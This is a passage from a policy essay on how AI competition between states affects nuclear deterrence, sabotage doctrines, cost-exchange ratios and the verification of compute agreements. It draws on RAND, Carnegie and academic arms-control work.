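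Hardening lowers p, at a cost that varies with the threat. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that builders could use proven technology today to make data centres that protect models from the most capable state attackers. The designs divide the system into strictly separated parts and use links that let data flow in only one direction. They are for running models, and training across thousands of connected chips would be harder to isolate. They also protect against theft and tampering more than against bombs. Reinforced buildings, underground halls and air defences can help against physical attack, but Brookings warns that they are expensive and may not hold against a long campaign of cheap drones or against attacks on the power supply. The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs $2 billion of additional cyber and physical defences by 2030.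 That is little compared with the cost of the computing they would protect, but defences on that budget are unlikely to stop a determined state.

A government trying to deter with sabotage also has trouble proving what it can do. The Soviet Union lost nothing when the United States counted its missile silos by satellite, but if a state revealed a flaw in its rival's data centres, the rival's engineers would repair it. A trial attack would carry the same risk. The rival may therefore underestimate the threat and go ahead, and the attacker can only guess at its success rate. Drones and missiles are easier to display, but they are the weapons a government would be most reluctant to fire at a nuclear-armed rival's data centres.

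## Enough to withstand a rival with better AI

A government that cannot stop its rival's AI, or won't risk trying, may still be safe if that AI cannot disarm or subdue it. This criterion is the closest of the candidates to assured destruction, because it depends only on what a state can withstand, however far ahead the rival is. Nuclear weapons are the obvious test case, since a state that can still devastate its attacker is very hard to subdue.

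Goldstein and Salib (2025) think in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear deterrence matters more than who wins the race for artificial general intelligence. If retaliatory forces survive, the loser gives up much of its power abroad but can still defend its own territory. If they do not, the winner can dictate terms to everyone.

The earlier formula for retaliation multiplied the number of warheads, a, by the fraction s that survives a first strike, the fraction p that gets through the enemy's defences, and the explosive power e of each. It took for granted that somebody could order the launch. If k is the chance that the order arrives, the expected retaliation is

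a × s × k × p × e.

A rival's AI could lower s by finding submarines and launchers, k by breaking into command networks, and p by improving missile defence. A state has enough as long as the rival cannot push any of these three close to zero.

### Finding every weapon at once

In a November 2025 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained why they expected nuclear deterrence to survive advances in AI, though they were less sure it would survive very sudden ones.

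Submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and the sounds a submarine makes are faint compared with the noise of the ocean. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. An attacker's best hope is to use AI to combine weak clues from sonar, the magnetic disturbance around a steel hull, satellite radar images of wakes, and underwater drones. Winter-Levy doubts that this would work well enough. It would take an enormous number of drones, most of which cannot stay out for long, and some sensors would have to be in waters where the other side could sabotage them. The submarines' owner could also jam signals or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

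The attacker has to find all the submarines, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is

0.95^10,

or 60 percent. To be 99 percent sure of getting them all, the attacker needs a 99.9 percent chance against each one. The assumption of independence favours the submarines, though. If one new kind of sensor revealed all ten, the attacker's odds would be much better than this, and a breakthrough of that sort is what people fear from AI.

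Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. AI is better suited to looking for these, because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades the trucks through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. AI could shrink the area an attacker has to bombard by orders of magnitude. Russia and China can respond by covering roads with netting, building dummy trucks, driving faster or moving at night under cloud.

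Lalwani and Winter-Levy stress that many of these measures are simple. If netting and dummies can defeat the best AI, a state needs almost no AI of its own to keep its missiles hidden, and its floor hardly depends on the rival's level b.

### Orders and interceptors

An attacker that cannot find the weapons might try to block the order to use them. The American command network has more than 150 systems, from satellites that watch for launches to airborne command posts. Some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground, which would survive a direct nuclear hit however well AI aimed it. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference and also the hardest to assess. Command networks probably have flaws, and even delaying an order could give an attacker time to hunt for launchers. But states give these networks several layers of backup, and an attacker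 cannot rehearse on the real network without seeming to start a war.

Some states have arranged to be able to retaliate even after their leaders are dead. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation, and the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system meant to retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed the leadership. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns of dangers that could become intertwined as AI spreads through nuclear command systems, so adding AI to the defender's own systems will not always raise k.

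Missile defence is furthest from working. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each about 55 percent accurate, according to *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an assessment by Pimpale, a fellow of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. If the United States fired four interceptors at each missile, it would stop that missile 96 percent of the time. But it would have enough for only 11 missiles, while China has hundreds, and the chance that at least one of the 11 got through would still be more than a third.

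Winter-Levy mentions that Americans have discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors, and a rival can stage misleading missile tests to spoil the data an AI would learn from. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop Poseidon, the nuclear-armed torpedo that Russia is developing, or a bomb that agents smuggled in.

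These arguments show that retaliation would be hard to eliminate, but not how much of it a state needs. Rodriguez (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, summarises their answer that even if a strike destroyed 95 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal, the remaining 5 percent could still do vast damage to the United States. Most academic theorists agree that such a strike would be pointless. But American policy has long leaned towards damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, AI would weaken deterrence well before it could find every submarine. The disagreement is about R, the retaliation needed to deter, which McNamara also had to settle by judgement.

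### Making a disarming strike affordable

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026), Pimpale argues that the obstacles to a disarming strike are mostly financial. Radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors all use technology that people already understand. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by doing most of the design, systems integration and paperwork that make it expensive. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford several enormous projects at once.

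A rival with better AI might put up enough radar satellites to watch the oceans for submarine wakes and the roads for missile launchers, along with laser satellites that can detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow the submarines that the satellites found, and about 100,000 interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that escaped the strike. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that this could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would make leaders more willing to consider one.

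The version Pimpale considers most feasible, a surprise attack in peacetime, weakens the argument from netting and dummy trucks. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, bombers sit at known airfields, and most countries have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders need more than 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a reply. The surviving fraction s therefore depends on a country's daily alert level as well as its equipment. A country can raise that level without any AI, but doing so costs money and increases the risk of accidents.

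Pimpale supports the forecast of a tenfold fall in costs with the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration take 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is the direct cost of the goods and services they sell. If AI did all the research, development, sales and administration for free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would also require cutting direct costs by two-thirds to four-fifths.

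Pimpale expects part of this, because the direct costs include engineers' salaries and purchased parts whose prices mostly cover engineering work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. But the costs of welders, propellant and test sites would remain. A tenfold fall in cost looks possible for some items but optimistic for a whole arsenal.

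### The cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which Cold War planners used to judge missile defence. For the state that wants to keep its ability to retaliate, the ratio is what it spends to restore a unit of retaliation divided by what the attacker spends to remove it:

ρ = (retaliator's cost) / (attacker's cost).

In Pimpale's example, another missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so ρ is 0.1 and the attacker is wasting its money. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, ρ is 10 and the attacker can win by outbuilding its rival. But that is a hundredfold fall in price, and the tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts would bring ρ only to 1.

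Suppose a state needs 100 missiles to get through, each missile costs $1 million, and each interceptor stops one missile. The attacker spends $1 billion on interceptors.

| Price of an interceptor | Cost-exchange ratio ρ | Missiles the attacker can stop | What the retaliator must spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.1 | 100 | $200 million |
| $1 million | 1 | 1,000 | $1.1 billion |
| $100,000 | 10 | 10,000 | $10.1 billion |

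In general, if c is the price of a missile, R the number that must get through and y the attacker's spending, the retaliator has to spend

x = c × R + ρ × y.

The first term is a fixed sum, like McNamara's 400 megatons. The second grows with the attacker's budget whenever ρ is above zero. For McNamara's missile submarines, ρ was close to zero, so the second term was negligible and planners could settle on a fixed number. As long as ρ is below one, a state can keep its ability to retaliate by spending no more than its attacker, provided both budgets are large enough. If ρ is above one, the state has to outspend the attacker, and no fixed arsenal is enough.

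AI enters through ρ. If AI divides the attacker's costs by A and the retaliator's by B, the new ratio is

ρ × A / B.

If both sides' costs fall tenfold, the ratio stays the same, however good their AI is. If the ratio starts at 0.1, it passes one only if A is more than ten times B. "Enough to retaliate" is therefore an absolute criterion only while the attacker's spending has no effect. Once that spending has an effect, the criterion becomes a limit on how far a state can fall behind its rival in AI and still be able to retaliate.

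The table understates the attacker's costs because, at any moment, most interceptors in orbit are too far away to hit a given missile. If one in 20 were close enough, the attacker would have to buy 20 interceptors for each missile. At $100,000 apiece, that would be $2 million per missile, and ρ would fall from 10 to 0.5. Convincing decoys would also force the attacker to buy more interceptors per missile. But the table also understates the retaliator's costs, because it counts only missiles. A real retaliator must also buy silos, trucks or submarines that survive the first strike, and these cost far more.

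### How far behind is too far

Pimpale puts the present American lead at about seven months and expects one country eventually to pull further ahead. Whether a lead of a given length could push the ratio past one depends on how quickly AI makes weapons cheaper. If costs fall tenfold every n years and the follower gets the same savings L years later, the leader's cost advantage is

A / B = 10^(L/n).

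If costs fall tenfold every five years, an eight-month lead gives an advantage of a factor of 1.4, and a two-year lead gives 2.5. The leader would need to be five years ahead to gain a factor of ten. If costs fell tenfold every year, a one-year lead would be enough. Such a pace is hard to imagine because weapons have to be built in factories and tested on ranges, but a government that expects AI to design both the weapons and the factories may not rule it out.

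Building the weapons also takes time. Pimpale estimates that a leader would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead before it could disarm a rival. During those years, the follower can add decoys, send more submarines to sea or put its trucks on the road. Pimpale argues that the leader will counter these measures faster than the follower can devise them, but accepts that a retaliatory force tends to be much easier to maintain than a defence against one.

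Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, those states are vulnerable for a time. A rival would see 100,000 interceptors going into orbit, although Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise orbital weapons as, for example, a data centre in space. Better software for searching existing satellite images would leave no visible sign. It could lower s without the rival noticing, and the rival would not fix a vulnerability it did not know about.

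Something like this happened during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Pimpale writes that in the 1980s the Navy could track almost all the Soviet missile submarines, and that a secret American study in 1983 found that a new missile might, on generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Winter-Levy thinks the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. Either way, Soviet forces were less secure than a count of warheads suggested, and Washington did not attack. This suggests that a period of vulnerability need not end in war, but one case is weak evidence of how leaders would behave if they expected the advantage to be permanent.

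### Cheap and dangerous repairs

A state that is losing the competition on cost can still restore its ability to retaliate in other ways. It can launch on warning, before the first enemy warhead lands. It can also let junior commanders fire without orders from the capital, or build its own version of Dead Hand. Goldstein and Salib describe an even more extreme option, in which a weaker state hides a stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote place and threatens to detonate them there if it is about to lose. Enough explosions might wreck the climate for everybody. Missile defence couldn't help, because the weapons would never leave the ground, so p would drop out of the formula.

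None of these steps requires good AI, and most are cheap, but each makes an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely. The security V(a, b) of both states therefore falls even though deterrence holds. A planner who looked only at retaliation would miss this and conclude that the weaker state had enough AI. A criterion for sufficient AI would have to require that a state can retaliate while keeping its weapons under control and leaving its leaders time to think.

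Secure retaliation also protects a state only against threats serious enough to justify using it. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, so a country with much better AI might win such wars whenever it liked. Lalwani and Winter-Levy put more weight on how little stronger states can extract from a nuclear-armed one. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, yet they can make it do little against its will. The two views are compatible, because a secure arsenal may keep a state from being conquered but fall far short of what it needs to protect distant allies.

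### Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout

Two strategies from RAND in 2026 extend the idea of withstanding a rival beyond nuclear weapons. One is Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, which is based on his expectation that progress towards superintelligence will be gradual and uneven. It combines a promise not to attack a rival's AI with better intelligence about foreign AI programmes, continued investment in AI, and resilience across society, from the power grid to disaster recovery. Mazarr considers resilience the most important part. He also wants the United States to keep enough means of retaliation that nobody could expect to get away with an attack.

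Mazarr writes that the investment is meant "to avoid falling decisively behind", which suggests a minimum, but he gives no number for it. He also writes of "staying even" and of "AI equivalence", which set a higher standard. A country can lag slightly without falling decisively behind, but a government that took "staying even" literally would have to respond to every foreign advance.

The cost-exchange ratio offers one way to define "decisively". A lag is decisive when the trailing state can no longer afford to restore its ability to retaliate as fast as the leader removes it. On the earlier figures, a decisive lag is five years if weapons become ten times cheaper every five years, and one year if they do so every year. Officials could follow the prices of satellites, interceptors and missiles, which are easier to observe than a secret AI model's abilities. They would still be guessing about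 the future, and the measure would cover nuclear retaliation but not the power grid.

Under AGI Rideout, Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop countermeasures to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The aim would be for the country to avoid disaster and keep its options open whatever course AI took, not to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down. Of the strategies discussed so far, this is the closest in spirit to sufficiency, because a country could follow it successfully while someone else was ahead.

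It is also short of numbers. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review and so a weak source, the paper sets no threshold for recognising AGI and relies on new institutions, including a Strategic AI Response Agency, to speed up countermeasures. A measurable level would probably have to be a response time. Suppose a rival needs f months to turn a detectable project into a working weapon, and a state needs w months to notice it and r months to field a countermeasure. The state has enough if

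w + r ≤ f.

Using the shorter of Pimpale's estimates, f is 24 months. A government that took six months to notice would have 18 months to respond, which is fast for a defence ministry but plausible. If better AI allowed the rival to build the weapon in 12 months, the government would have only six. Governments could measure r through exercises, as they do for disaster relief, but f depends on the rival and shrinks as the rival's AI improves.

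Even resilience may turn out to be relative, because a country could survive every AI accident and still end up weaker than a more resilient rival. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also from RAND, examines how well countries cope with the ordinary accidents that AI will cause, and finds that a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive one. If two economies started at the same size and fewer failures let one grow one percentage point faster each year, it would be 28 percent larger than the other after 25 years.

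A later RAND paper moves further from setting a fixed level. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, it proposes a "Freedom of Action" strategy, under which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open, for instance on ways to find out how much computing power others have and on emergency plans. Keeping options open is sensible when nobody knows how AI will develop. But the strategy also aims to secure American geopolitical advantage, and a rival cannot share that goal, though it could share the goal of being hard to disarm.

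### Hardened projects and sabotage

Both RAND strategies would protect the AI projects that Hendrycks and colleagues want to leave exposed to sabotage. The conflict is sharpest for a state that fears for its nuclear forces, because a leader that protects its AI projects removes one of that state's options for keeping its deterrent. Pimpale lists sabotage of the leader's AI among the ways such a state could keep its deterrent, but warns that it works only if it comes early.

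In the earlier example of a sabotage campaign, the attacker would need 96 months to catch up instead of 24 if the leader spread its project over four sites. A follower facing that delay would have more reason to build missiles or to launch on warning. Beijing could therefore see hardening that Washington considers purely defensive as preparation for a bid for dominance.

How much this matters depends on the pace of AI progress. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual and uneven, a protected AI project gives its owner no sudden power to disarm anyone, and the follower loses little when sabotage stops working. If progress is abrupt, protection could prevent the follower from sabotaging a project that would end its security. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, takes the opposite approach to the RAND strategies. In it, humanity delays superintelligence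 until 2040 and deliberately enters a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which leaving compute open to attack is part of the settlement.

A government could try to get some of both by hardening its power grid, hospitals and nuclear command while leaving its largest training sites exposed. That would protect what a rival might attack to subdue the country, without protecting a bid for dominance. But a modern defence needs AI too. If the grid depends on AI to find and repair flaws, the government must also protect the data centres that run it. Small, well-guarded sites for running finished models might be enough for that job, and they would be poor places to train a frontier model. However, their chips could also run AI researchers, and a rival could not tell from outside the building which work the chips were doing.

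## Whether each side could check the other's level

Inspectors who entered such a building could find out what the chips were doing, but they would also see things the owner had good reason to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this side effect of inspection is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain why such limits are rare, since a government can always prove its compliance by opening its territory to the other side.

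One of their cases is Iraq in the 1990s. Inspectors looking for weapons of mass destruction needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office protected him, while the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Iraq kept obstructing inspections even after it had suspended the programmes, and senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide.

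### When openness rules out an agreement

Coe and Vaynman model one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out their discount for future gains, the first state keeps an agreement if

[λ + q(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and q is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the state can lose if the agreement collapses, G is what it gains by having the new weapon instead of being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

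If k is 1, S is 10, G is 50 and λ is 10 percent, the watching state needs at least a 33 percent chance of detection in each period. If faster technology raises λ to 20 percent and nothing else changes, it needs 88 percent. If the weapon is worth only 20 and λ is still 10 percent, it needs no monitoring at all. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state also gains less by cheating on a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons than by cheating on a complete ban, so the limit needs less monitoring.

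More openness raises q, but it also teaches the watching state things that would help it in a war or an arms race. Above some level, q_max, that state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. If q_min is the lowest detection rate that deters cheating, an agreement that relies on inspections is possible only when

q_min ≤ q_max.

If satellites and spies can supply q_min without inspections, the problem disappears, as it did in the SALT talks, because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. If satellites and spies cannot supply it, and q_min is above q_max, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would be better off with one.

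The model also implies that if inspections leaked nothing useful, two states could always reach an agreement, even about a weapon expected to give a quick and decisive advantage. The secrets inside data centres might therefore be a greater obstacle to an AI treaty than the size of the advantage AI could give.

### Three inspections or seven

The superpowers faced this problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. It suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960 and had come down to seven by February 1963, as TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* records. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three a year were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

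Suppose seismographs picked up 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose at random which ones to visit. Three inspections would give them a 28 percent chance of visiting at least one test site, and seven would give them a 55 percent chance. Real inspectors would have chosen better than at random, but even seven inspections would not have given certainty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) observes that both three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept.

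The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and automatic seismic stations. They exchanged lists of stations and measurements of background noise in January 1963, but the Soviet side ended those talks at the end of the month, according to the State Department's *258. Editorial Note*. In July, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered, according to the department's *338. Editorial Note*. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and required no inspections. Underground tests, the only kind whose ban would have required inspectors, remained legal. An AI treaty could likewise limit what is easy to see and leave out what matters most.

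### An agreement to declare training runs

Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, considers a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. Undeclared runs above the threshold would be illegal.

National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A secretariat run jointly by the two countries would receive narrowly defined reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could ask for a controlled visit. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Other countries that host chips or cloud services would also have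 to cooperate.

To check that a run stayed below the threshold, the secretariat might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, what passes over the network and what the training program does. The same facts could reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for its military or intelligence services. They could also show how a laboratory organises its most valuable work. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report for a similar reason.

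Inspectors also have to discover a forbidden training run before it ends. If the developers have already trained and copied the model, Daley writes, the discovery provides information but no warning. He therefore wants chips that report during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that start with extra inspections or the loss of market access.

The time a side would have to respond to an undeclared training run depends on the size of the other side's cluster. At half their top speed on low-precision arithmetic, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in 12 days. They would need another 46 days to complete a run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26. If the threshold were 10^26, the other side would have those 46 days to notice the run, challenge it and respond. A cluster as large as Colossus 2, with more than a million H100-equivalents, would leave about four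 days, so monthly reports would come too late.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley's case includes warnings from the history of arms control. Evidence of compliance comes mixed with secrets, as Coe and Vaynman point out. Better monitoring can also mean better spying, and *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had made the same argument about small satellites and AI. Even a series of dull summary reports might let an AI system work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, especially if combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. The inspected country also has to allow for what future AI could extract from old records.

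Daley also warns that politics determines how much verification is adequate, a point he takes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. During the test-ban debate, scientists knew that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity would produce a weaker seismic signal. How well this would hide a test depended on the rock, the construction and the other traces the test left. Opponents of the ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard this would be to do and what would happen to a country caught doing it. A compute threshold would invite similar arguments over how large a hidden run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly they must find it, and how to add up a run spread over several sites.

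Daley's central claim is that solving one of these problems can worsen another. A country that fears spying limits the data it hands over, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement cite this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. AI speeds up this cycle because it helps inspectors both detect cheating and uncover other secrets.

A simple version of the trade-off shows why. Suppose each unit of access adds α to the chance of detection and leaks an amount β of useful secrets, and the inspected country can tolerate a total leak of L. Inspectors need at least q_min/α units of access, and the country will allow at most L/β. An agreement is possible only if

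β / α ≤ L / q_min.

If better AI doubles both α and β, inspectors need half as many visits but each visit reveals twice as much, so agreement is no easier. If β rises faster than α, agreement becomes harder even though monitoring has improved. Political opponents can also block a deal by raising q_min.

Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They think hawks cause trouble mainly because inspections strict enough to satisfy them would reveal too much. If so, an inspection method that revealed very little would also remove most of the political problem, though on Gallagher's view determined opponents would find another doubt to exploit. The 1980s talks on medium-range missiles partly support Coe and Vaynman, since the superpowers reached agreement after finding less revealing inspections. But by then Soviet leaders had also decided that their military was exaggerating the danger,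 so the politics had changed as well as the inspections.

### Warning instead of a ceiling

Daley's agreement would not cap capability, so both countries could train models as large as they liked. He accepts that this makes it weaker than an agreement with a cap, but it would make surprises less harmful. The agreement is most plausible when neither country is sure that a lead would last. If a large lead could make a country permanently dominant, the leader would gain from secrecy and have little reason to join, though the follower might welcome the warning.

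Two governments could agree to warn each other of their largest training runs without settling how much AI is enough, so neither would have to accept a limit below what it thought it needed. But the warnings would show a rival that had set a trigger for sabotage which project to attack and when. A government that expected such attacks would be foolish to announce its runs. The agreement may therefore also need a promise not to attack AI projects, like the one Mazarr proposes.

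### What a saboteur has to see

MAIM depends on observation even more than a treaty does, because states would sabotage a rival based on what they observed. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that states would often observe too little. A government that watched only compute, chips and data centres could miss advances in algorithms, model design or the use of data. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, partly because its developers had needed much less hardware than their American rivals.

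A breakthrough might arrive too quickly for spies to recognise it. Arnold counted at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier AI, many with several sites, and thought leading Chinese laboratories would be harder to penetrate than American ones. Spying is also risky because the target cannot easily tell whether an agent is checking on its progress or stealing its methods. A state that fears sabotage might also spread false information to look further behind than it is.

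Arnold distinguishes two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was trying to build superintelligence, or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until China had won. False alarms would probably be common, because genuine bids for dominance would be rare. Suppose a country has 50 large AI projects, one of which is a genuine bid. If its rival's spies recognise a genuine bid 90 percent of the time and mistake an ordinary project for one 5 percent of the time, 73 percent of their alarms will be false.

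A frightened government might attack anyway. If it thought domination would be ten times as bad as the conflict its attack would cause, even a 27 percent chance that the alarm was correct would be enough to justify attacking.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility endangers any AI race, with or without MAIM. Governments that cannot see each other's progress may indeed panic under any doctrine, but the doctrine affects how much harm a mistake can do. A government that has prepared to withstand its rival's AI can answer a false alarm by spending more on defences, whereas a government following MAIM may attack the laboratories of a nuclear power.

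*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, contains a related disagreement. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states misjudge each other's AI, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous in itself because it makes companies and countries neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument requires transparency as well as speed, and the editors say competition might make transparency less likely.

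### When civilian and military AI look alike

Some technologies are easier to monitor than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) assesses 24 weapons technologies by how easily outsiders can tell their military uses from their civilian ones and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widespread, a close look will reveal many unrelated secrets.

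Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few other uses, so states have been able to limit them. Civilian nuclear technology resembles its military counterpart, but its uses are narrow enough that states have accepted intrusive inspections. Shipbuilding is widespread, but warships are easy to recognise. In the 1920s, the great powers limited large warships without inspections because nobody could hide a battleship under construction. They failed to limit air forces, partly because a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to making bombers.

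Drones, cyberweapons and space weapons are both widespread and hard to tell from civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and found that states had reached almost no agreements on technologies in it. They expect AI to fall into it too. Inspectors would have to study an AI system's inner workings to learn whether it was military, which could reveal secrets about both weapons and commercial products.

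Analysts disagree about whether verification suits AI at all. NIPP (2026), a defence think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that states compete over its inputs, such as chip factories, energy and skilled people. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI can be verified and independently audited.

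Verification depends heavily on what an agreement limits. If it banned military AI, inspectors would have to judge each system's purpose. If it covered every training run above a certain size, they would only have to tell training from other computing work and measure its size. Cheating would be easier to detect under the second kind of agreement, but the same cluster may also do intelligence analysis that its owner wants to hide. Daley therefore places large clusters between missile silos, which are easy to recognise from outside, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

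Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could regulate what others do with AI instead of what they possess. Harmful actions are easier to observe than possession, but states could respond only after the damage. In their 2025 essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through special hardware or watermarks that outsiders could verify. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from rich markets. But a state planning to cheat could run an unmarked copy of its military software on civilian chips.

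### What outsiders can see

The candidate metrics differ greatly in how much a rival can learn from outside and in what a closer look would expose.

| What a rival wants to check | What it can see from outside | What closer inspection would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and chips | Buildings, power lines and cooling; some chip sales | Bottlenecks and military users |
| Training runs | Power use, and only roughly | A laboratory's methods and schedule |
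| Tested capability | Models that anyone can use or download | Unreleased models and their weaknesses |
| Algorithms | Published papers and hiring | Ideas that the rival could copy |
| Capacity for sabotage | Drones, missiles and past attacks | The flaws that an attack would use |
| Ability to withstand attack | Some weapons and spare equipment | Weak points in power grids and command networks |

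Data centres are the easiest to see and algorithms the hardest, since a state can hide an algorithm in a small file. Testing the other side's level requires access to its strongest models, including any it has kept secret. To verify a lead, each country would have to show the other its best unreleased model.

A capacity for cyber sabotage loses its value when shown, and resilience is also awkward to demonstrate. Britain opposed arms inspections between the world wars partly because they would have revealed its low military stocks, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". A government that let a rival test its power grid would also risk revealing weakness.

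### Checking chips without learning their secrets

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) lists three ways to verify limits on military AI. States could allow intrusive inspections, regulate features visible from outside, such as a weapon's size or payload, or restrict computing hardware. Regulating visible features might help with drones, but a model has no size or payload that an inspector could see. Restricting hardware looks more promising for large training runs, which need many chips running for days or weeks.

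In a chip-based scheme, each chip would keep a record of its work and sign it with a secret key built into the hardware. Inspectors could check the signature to confirm that the record came from that chip and that nobody had changed it. The owner could then use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. For example, the owner might prove that no training run on a cluster had exceeded 10^26 operations while keeping the model, data and training method secret.

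The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a physical version of this idea. The United States wanted to know whether a Soviet factory that made permitted missiles was also still making banned ones. American experts devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving the factory without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged that the sensor and limited inspections would detect enough of them.

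Computing is harder to filter in this way, and as of August 2026 the methods remained unproven between hostile states. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced the leakage of secrets in six narrow verification tasks. Whether a complete system could protect secrets from a hostile government is, in his word, "conjecture". A zero-knowledge proof limits what inspectors learn from the proof itself, and only under stated assumptions. It does not stop spies from watching a site's power use or recruiting its staff. Records from registered chips do not cover unregistered ones, so inspectors would still need a reliable inventory.

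Daley wants designers to specify what each method could reveal, test it against repeated questions and limit how long inspectors keep the data. The inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants a panel that both sides trust to test ways of cheating and publish how likely inspectors are to miss them, but not how to carry them out. Such tests would make it harder for opponents to bring up a new technical objection whenever agreement came close.

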